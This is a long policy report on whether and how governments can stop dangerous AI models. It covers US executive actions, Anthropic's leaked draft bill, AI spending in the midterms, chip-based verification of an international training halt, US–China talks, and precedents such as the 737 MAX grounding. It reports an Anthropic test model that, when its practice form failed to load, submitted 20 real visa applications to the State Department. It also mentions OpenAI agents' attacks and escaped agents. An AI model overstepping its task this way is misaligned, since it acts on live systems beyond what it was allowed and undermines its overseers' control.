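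The same administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. A government can want the industry to move fast and still stop a single model it considers a security risk. But the June directive also took an American model away from American customers, which is hard to square with a policy of beating China. The directive and the policy are easier to reconcile if the administration mainly objects to being bound by rules. The unpublished directive left officials free to decide when to stop a model, whereas a law setting out when they must do so would limit them as well as the companies.

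On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who is suspicious of AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption, and David Sacks takes part from outside government. The group's recommendations to the president are due within 120 days, in February 2027, and are to cover both the risks of AI and the possible harm from too much regulation.

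The Force soon responded to an incident at Anthropic, which disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. The department processed none of the applications. The Force then declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

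At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the Force chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. It also asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

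Clayton says that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he also wants to avoid "holding people back". Unlike police, who can rely on existing laws, the Force was still considering whether companies should have a legal duty to report. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her criticism is fair, since a later president could drop the arrangement as easily as Trump created it. Still, the Force moved from a disclosed incident to a reporting demand within days, much faster than Congress works.

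### Pre-emption and the leaked bill

Much of the fight in Congress is over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies say differing state rules are expensive to follow. Most Democrats don't want a weak federal law to cancel stronger ones in California, Illinois and New York.

In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune worked on another bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

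*Politico* published Anthropic's leaked draft bill on 16 October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out its main terms. Before the government could block a model, the danger would have to be both foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or severely injured. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block it, and no other agency could stop a model on its own. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

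Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. He seems to be right. The draft would probably have ruled out the June directive, because the evidence then concerned minor software flaws and no judge had approved the action. Officials probably couldn't have used the draft before the Hugging Face attack either, as the attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

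Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspects that Anthropic fears government action against itself more than government inaction on everyone else. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's federal proposals six weeks later left more room for state laws. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the backlash had some effect.

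### What AI money achieved in the elections

Two rival networks of political committees spent more than $110 million between them on the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
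| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| The Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in closer contests. Its network and an allied committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

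Democrats won both chambers in a strong year for the party, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of their views on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. But one crypto committee accounted for $166 million of the two industries' spending, so her finding reflects crypto spending more than AI spending.

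The June primary in New York is more informative, because AI regulation was the reason both networks took part. Bores lost even though his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents. But Leading the Future lost funding by defeating him. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that by the autumn both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections.

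Money doesn't reliably buy a politician's position either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Money can buy access, which is more useful for blocking a bill than for passing one. A bill has to get through both chambers, where most need 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, while an opponent only has to block it at one of these stages.

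Some of the election winners want to use their new powers on AI companies. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked that executives would "need to plant new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, will enter the House in January. Cities acted sooner, and 43 voted to restrict data centres. Those votes could make computing scarcer and more expensive over the years, but they don't stop a model already running elsewhere.

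### Why officials hesitate

Stopping a model causes visible losses for its users and its developer, and those people know whom to blame. If the stop prevents an attack, nobody can point to the attack that didn't happen. Suppose an official takes one unit of blame for ordering a stop. If the official does nothing and a disaster follows, the blame is ten units, but there is only an even chance that people will learn that someone could have prevented it. An official who cares only about blame prefers to stop the model when the probability of disaster, p, satisfies

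p × 0.5 × 10 > 1

which means when p is above 20 percent. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model for $2 billion was worthwhile for society at 4 percent.

After a series of famous incidents, the official might expect 50 units of blame and be sure of being found out. The threshold then falls to 2 percent, and the official begins stopping models that society would be better off keeping. These invented numbers illustrate how the same incentive can make officials too reluctant to stop models before a disaster and too eager to stop them afterward.

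California's governor, Gavin Newsom, changed his position much as this would predict. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. In November 2026 he promoted a report by four experts he had convened after the summer's attacks. The report recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommends cutting the usual deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and allowing limits on using AI to design AI.

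Both the evidence and Newsom's incentives had changed. He is widely expected to run for president, and proposing a shutdown power earns him credit now. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to sign the law and take the blame for using it. In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A lawsuit is safer for an official than a shutdown because people keep the service while the court considers the case.

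Divided responsibility also slowed the response. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The only outside investigation was therefore the one OpenAI had agreed to, even if each authority followed its own rules.

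Agencies also lack staff, so they rely on private auditors. The European Commission's evaluation team, for example, has 36 people. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. That would remove some of the pressure, but officials would still need enough expertise to understand what the auditors told them.

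It is hard to tell from 2026 whether attention to dangerous AI fades, because new incidents kept happening before people could forget the last one. Those incidents led to hearings, lawsuits and a presidential task force in less than five months. Creating a power to stop a model takes longer, because legislators have to agree on who can use it and when. If there are few incidents in spring 2027, legislators could lose interest and leave the bills unfinished.

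### The case for reluctance

Officials may also have good reasons not to want a stopping power. Bullock, who criticised Anthropic's draft for its weak shutdown authority, accepts that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit that authority if they don't trust the executive. A president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers more easily than almost any other provision in these bills. No public evidence shows that the June directive was meant to punish Anthropic, but without published reasons, outsiders can't rule that out.

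A stop might also delay real benefits. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, in November 2026. A halt on frontier training a year or two earlier might have postponed that result, along with medical discoveries that matter to more people. This argument is much weaker against suspending one model for a few weeks while its developer repairs it.

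The risk of abuse seems the stronger of the two objections, but it is a reason to limit the power to stop a model rather than reject it. The June directive shows that a president doesn't need a new law to stop a model. A statute that required a written explanation and a prompt hearing before a judge would constrain a hostile president more than export controls do, provided it also prevented the president from using export controls instead. Anthropic's draft got this part roughly right, but it combined review by a judge with a threshold so high that officials might have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent before they could ask for an order.

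## Could rival states agree on a halt and verify it?

Rival states could check some parts of a halt today. They can count chips as they leave the factory, inspect known data centres and use satellites to look for new chip factories. Finding a small hidden data centre is much harder. Chips that enforce a limit on training did not exist in 2025, even as working prototypes. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to limit development.

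### Why a halt would target chips

Training a frontier model takes data, training methods and compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats compute as the main point at which governments can intervene, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, while an employee can carry data and methods across a border on a disk. A few dozen advanced factories make most of the necessary chips, and these factories are too large, expensive and fragile for a state to hide or replace easily.

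The chips also use a lot of power. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used to train models, draws up to 700 watts. Ten thousand of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, and a large site's power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer limits on compute over limits on a model's abilities, because testers may not test for the ability that turns out to be dangerous. Officials can also apply a compute limit before the model exists. Some proposals cap the total number of operations in a training run, often at 10²⁵ FLOP. Others cap the speed of a chip cluster, for example at 10²⁰ operations a second.

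An agreement that monitored only clusters above the speed limit would miss many that could break its cap on training. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so a cluster would need 100,000 of them to reach the speed limit. If training achieves 40 percent of full speed, a cluster just below that limit would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

### The machinery of a halt

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could support a halt and grade each one's technical readiness. They grade 15 as high, meaning no technical obstacle remains, and 12 as medium, meaning the measure needs significant work. They grade the other eight as low because they lack a working prototype or nobody has defined important parts of them. The grades are preliminary estimates from mid-2025.

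| Measure | Readiness | What a halt would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Track chips through makers and distributors | High | Records of chips already sold, and cooperation from every country that makes them |
| Inspect data centres | High | Inspectors with a right to enter |
| Confirm that a chip factory has shut | High | An agreement to shut it |
| Fit cut-off switches or limit connections in data centres | High | Installation at each site, and protection against tampering |
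| Move compute into a few registered data centres | Medium | The owners' consent, or a law that compels them |
| Place auditors inside developers | Medium | Similar access in rival countries |
| Make chips report their own location | Low | A design that owners can't fool |
| Make chips enforce limits on training | Low | A working design, and years to replace older chips |
| Restrict personal computers and gaming chips | Low | A method that people would accept |

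A high grade doesn't mean any government has adopted the measure. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but in November 2026 it was still investigating possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese companies had also been able to rent chips in other countries, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. A halt would need checks on customers as well as chips, because a record of where a chip is doesn't show who is using it.

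At least one measure has advanced since 2025, as METR now has a team inside Anthropic. That arrangement could be a model for treaty auditors, although a company that invites an American nonprofit might be less willing to admit a Chinese inspector.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building part of a "pause button" into chips. One design counts a chip's operations and stops it at a set limit. Another, offline licensing, lets a chip work only until it has used up an allowance, after which the owner must get a new licence. A third fixes which chips can exchange data at high speed, so nobody can join many small clusters into a large one.

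Suppose a company buys 5,000 licensed chips. The seller checks the company's identity and enters the chips in a global registry, and the authority gives the chips a computing allowance large enough for ordinary work. If the company starts a forbidden training run, the chips use up the allowance before the run finishes, and the authority refuses to renew it. Auditors can later check the chips in the building against the registry. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money in advance and inspectors examine the accounts afterwards.

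They accept that the hardware isn't ready. Even when it is, chips already in data centres won't have it, so their owners would have to replace them or let inspectors watch them. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the controls out, so Barnett and colleagues include factory inspections.

A limit on training would leave existing models running. Such a limit may be enough if the danger comes from models nobody has built yet. If a dangerous model already exists, authorities would also have to restrict its use and its post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a trained model. Barnett and colleagues suggest judging what a data centre is doing from measurements taken outside the chips, or making chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. These chips would let hospitals and businesses keep their tools, but wouldn't stop a company from using a running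 model to design its successor.

A simpler plan would stop the production of new AI chips and leave existing ones alone. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check that a factory had shut, without seeing anyone's models. Barnett and colleagues think this plan could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted early enough. But in 2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. If it has grown at that rate, it had increased about fivefold by December 2026, and a production ban would leave all of it in use.

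Researchers can also make up for missing chips by finding more efficient ways to train AI systems. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider banning some lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers and tracking important researchers' locations and employers. They acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. In the United States, a research ban would also face the constitutional objections that Mark and Scher raised to classifying private research. Controls on research are the most troubling measures on the list, but a halt without them might not last long.

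### How small could a secret project be?

A secret project with 10,000 H100 chips, each working at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do

10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The secret cluster would reach that total in about 58 days.

If training methods became three times as efficient every year, achieving the same result would take a third as much compute as the year before. A cheat planning a 58-day training run would therefore need fewer chips the longer the halt lasted.

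| Years after the halt begins | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100 chips for a 58-day run | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,300 | 2.3 MW |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 0.8 MW |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 120 | 90 kW |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10²² | 14 | 10 kW |

A fixed cap would therefore become weaker every year. After two years, developers could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the halt began. Officials would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep blocking the same models.

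Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the cap regularly and lower it whenever somebody matches an earlier model's test results with less compute. A lower cap would extend the rules to more people, and eventually to universities and small firms. By the sixth year, inspectors would be looking for a couple of servers that could fit in an ordinary office.

A real halt would probably weaken more slowly than the table shows. Companies discover efficient methods partly by running large experiments, which a halt would prevent. If efficiency improved by only 20 percent a year, the secret project would still need about 6,900 chips after two years.

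GPT-4 is also too modest a target, because it dates from 2023 and companies already sell much more capable models. Training a model that needed 100 times GPT-4's compute would take almost 16 years on the original 10,000 chips. But if efficiency tripled every year, then after four years the same chips could train it in about 71 days. A halt could keep a small secret project from reaching the frontier for several years, but preventing that for decades would also require slowing research.

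Accurate records would become more important as the number of chips needed to violate a halt fell. If the world had 10 million H100-class chips and inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 chips would be missing. Two years later, a gap of about 0.01 percent, or 1,000 chips, would be enough for a violation. Chip sellers may be able to account for new shipments that precisely, but tracing chips that have already passed through several owners would be much harder.

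A smaller cluster is easier to hide, but it takes longer to finish a run. If inspectors, spies and informants had a 10 percent chance of finding the 10,000-chip site in any month, a two-month run would escape them 81 percent of the time. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 19 months for the same run. Even if its smaller size cut the monthly chance of discovery to 5 percent, it would escape only about 38 percent of the time. Whistleblowers would matter a great deal, since even a site that can't be identified from satellite images needs engineers, who could report it.

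A cheater might not have to train a model from scratch. It could steal the weights of a frontier model and improve them with much less compute. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider protecting weights and limiting open release essential to most plans for a halt. Even a complete count of a state's chips would not prevent this theft if its developers guarded their weights poorly.

### Agreements on offer

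A state that is tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain against the chance of discovery. If success is worth G, discovery costs P, and the chance of discovery in time is d, cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × P

so the other states need d to be above G ÷ (G + P). When the prize and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough. When the prize is ten times the penalty, the chance has to be about 91 percent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance would be very hard to deter, while one that expected to lose control of the system would have little reason to cheat at all.

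| Agreement | Who must join | How the others catch a cheat | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | The United States and China, then every country with many AI chips | Chip records, inspections and spying | It requires intrusive controls for years, perhaps decades |
| Ban on making AI chips | Countries with advanced chip factories | Satellites, electricity use and inspections | Existing chips keep working |
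| Narrow US–China deal | Those two countries | Incident reports, and spying on military systems | Companies can keep building more capable models |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody signs, but at least two states must be able to carry out the threat | Spying | An attack could start a war |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher proposed their Off Switch, has developed the option of a global halt furthest. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and track chips to verify compliance.

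Barnett and Scher rate a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for "lock-in", in which harmful political conditions become permanent. Anyone who wanted to dominate the world would want control of an authority that could switch off data centres anywhere. They also concede that a halt is difficult to implement, delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy, because humanity would still need to learn how to build the technology safely before lifting the halt.

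Some countries would stay outside the agreement. Members could refuse to sell them chips, which would work as long as members controlled the supply. The agreement would also need a rule for ending the halt, and rival governments might disagree about when it was safe to resume.

The United States and China could make a narrow deal to limit particular dangers without slowing AI in general. They might promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, prevent models from helping terrorists make pathogens, or report AI agents that escape into the other country's systems. Neither side would have to reveal how many chips it had.

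A deal limited to specific dangers is much easier to sign than a broad one, but sometimes harder to verify. An inspector can count chips, but can't easily establish whether an officer considered a strike before approving it or merely pressed a button when a machine recommended it. A narrow deal also doesn't cover dangers its signatories failed to list. It is best suited to dangers that both governments already recognise, and it could give officials practice for a broader agreement.

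**Threatened sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. Each state would hold back because it expected its own project to fail. The strategy also includes export controls and stronger security to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

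Barnett and Scher object that the threat works only while rivals can see and damage one another's projects. Security would have to keep out criminals but still let in foreign spies. Rivals can most easily see and damage projects while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in places they can find. This would become harder if training shrank as in the table above, or if states moved their data centres underground. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

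Accidents would make deterrence more dangerous. If an escaped American AI agent disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake it for the threatened sabotage and retaliate. Deterrence also gives states more time without making anyone's AI safer. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

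Deterrence is the only one of these options that can begin without anyone's consent, so the world may end up relying on it if negotiations fail. That possibility is worth planning for, but it is a poor reason to prefer deterrence to the other options.

### US–China talks

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they agreed in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described that month's exchanges as candid and constructive.

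After the presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two texts match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

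The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. But officials still had to define an incident and decide who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so.

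The United States hadn't completed the first of Triolo's steps, since no federal law required such reports. OpenAI's incidents suggest that even with a legal duty to report, information might not reach the channel when it was most needed. The company was slow to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack and to report the Medicare breach. If either target had been Chinese, the US government might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing at first. A good channel would need to accept reports from the victim as well as from the agent's country of origin.

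After Trump and Xi held their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should start a major military operation by itself. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. But VOA reports that no written statement from Shenzhen included the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored.

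The next session of the dialogue was due in November, and United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, was still calling for a new topic, namely what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the officials met on the 27th. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen within the promised month, but their conversation was no substitute for a working session on testing or incident reports.

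Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help prepare for a narrow deal, but a halt would require a much bigger change. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship allows, according to VOA.

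The rivalry over chips also complicates the talks. Washington announced its new restrictions on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls and a verified halt both depend on knowing where chips are, so China is unlikely to hand over a list of its chips while it expects the United States to use that list to take them away.

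The United Nations offers a wider forum but no power to stop development. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI and an annual dialogue among governments, both covering only civilian AI. They could help countries other than the United States and China agree on what the dangers are, and a treaty would eventually need those countries' support. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

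### Would China keep an agreement?

Opponents of a halt often argue that China would sign and then cheat. China does have reasons to keep developing AI. McGuire says it is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Chinese developers also publish many of the leading open-weight models, so a ban on releasing powerful weights would disrupt a strategy that has worked well for them.

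China's existing rules suggest it could enforce a halt at home. Its regulators can already suspend an AI service, and because the government licenses and monitors technology companies, it would probably find it easier than Washington would to stop a domestic training run. But these powers are meant mainly for controlling information, and they don't show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

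China's stated position is compatible with an agreement. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). In July 2025, China also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Such statements are easy to make, and none of them commits China to a limit on compute. But China's ruling party works hard to prevent challenges to its authority, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding AI systems that nobody can control.

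A halt's appeal to China depends largely on how China expects the race to end. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making AI chips. If Chinese leaders agree, a halt might appeal to them because it would stop the United States from using its larger supply of chips to pull further ahead. They would have less reason to accept one if they expect to catch up, since it would keep China behind. An offer to let China keep its existing chips and share in the benefits of safe models might make a halt more attractive in either case.

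The United States would also have to persuade China of its good faith. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would never accept a halt, or that the next president would abandon one.

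A verified agreement does not require complete trust, because it is meant for governments that expect cheating. Its success depends on whether they can discover a violation early and respond. It is therefore too strong to claim either that China would never comply or that its interest in safety would be enough to ensure compliance. The incident channel could provide some early evidence of each government's willingness to keep a larger agreement, with little effort. If either government used it to report an embarrassing accident before the other found out, that would be better evidence than another joint statement.

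## What do earlier halts of dangerous technologies show?

Regulators have grounded an aircraft worldwide within days of a crash, and governments have ended almost all production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the international ban on biological weapons for some 17 years. Halts have tended to work when few companies made the product, users could switch to something else, the harm was plain, outsiders could check compliance, and somebody already had the authority to act. Stopping one hosted AI model meets most of these conditions, while halting frontier training meets far fewer.

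| Case | Trigger | Authority | Speed | Compliance | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Second fatal crash in five months | National and European regulators | One to three days after the second crash | Airlines parked the fleet | After specified repairs |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the company left out the footage | California's motor vehicle department | 22 days | Cruise stopped across the country | No driverless return in California |
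| Co-proxamol, a British painkiller, 2005 | Hundreds of overdose deaths a year | Medicines regulator | Phased out over about three years | Prescriptions fell sharply | None |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Crashes involving inattentive drivers | Road-safety regulator | Two years of investigation, then a quick update | Tesla updated the cars remotely | The cars never stopped |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear of dangerous new microbes | None; scientists asked one another | About a year after the first public warning | No known violation | Graded safety rules |
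| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Loss of ozone | International treaty | 13 years after the first warning | Nearly complete, with some cheating | None for most uses |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected MCAS, flight-control software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

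That decision was less reckless than it looks, because the forecast implied only about a 2 percent chance of a crash before the repair. The forecast was for 15 crashes in a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, or one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would fly only about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months before the repair.

The analysts had assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to the fault. If one in ten did, the chance would have been about 20 percent. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this test.

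An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. At nine the next morning, China's regulator told airlines to stop flying the model by six that evening, according to Business Traveller's *Chinese airlines suspend Boeing 737 Max 8 flights following Ethiopian Airlines crash* (2019). The regulator knew only that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed during take-off with "some degree of similarity", as DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reports. The European regulator, EASA, followed on 12 March with a suspension that it called a precaution and that also covered foreign airlines flying into Europe.

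That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The next morning Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 pm. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that President Trump had also called for an order, so the new evidence may not have been the only reason.

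In *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA set out its evidence, its legal authority, the penalties and a 60-day deadline for challenging the order in court. The public got none of this information with the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. The FAA order also let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An order to stop AI agents in the middle of a task would need a similar provision.

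The FAA didn't set restart conditions until it had finished a 20-month review. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists the conditions as new flight-control and display software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a test flight for each aircraft. The long stop also gave engineers time to discover unrelated faults. In January 2020, for instance, both flight-control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update.

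Each government decided for itself when to let the Boeing 737 Max return to service. Chinese airlines carried no passengers on it until January 2023, according to Caixin's *China Flies First Boeing 737 Max Passenger Flight Since 2019* (2023), more than two years after the FAA lifted its order. The countries had never agreed on a common threshold for stopping or restarting flights, and they didn't need one because each could keep the aircraft out of its own airspace. A country can't as easily keep out an AI agent running on foreign servers.

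### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the state's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The Robot Report says that Cruise denied withholding footage but paused its operations nationwide.

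California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information as one of the grounds for the suspension. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator suspend a model because its developer had hidden evidence, without first proving how dangerous the model was. This power would be useful because developers hold most of the evidence about their models.

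The suspension was to last until Cruise convinced the department that it had fixed the faults. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that the business had been losing money, so the suspension was probably only one cause of GM's decision. But a temporary stop can put a financially weak company out of business, which gives it a strong reason to hide an accident.

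### Tablets and software updates

British doctors widely prescribed the painkiller co-proxamol until 2005, although a fairly small overdose could kill. The medicines regulator announced the drug's withdrawal that January and gave doctors until the end of 2007 to move patients to other medicines, but it didn't try to collect every tablet from people's homes.

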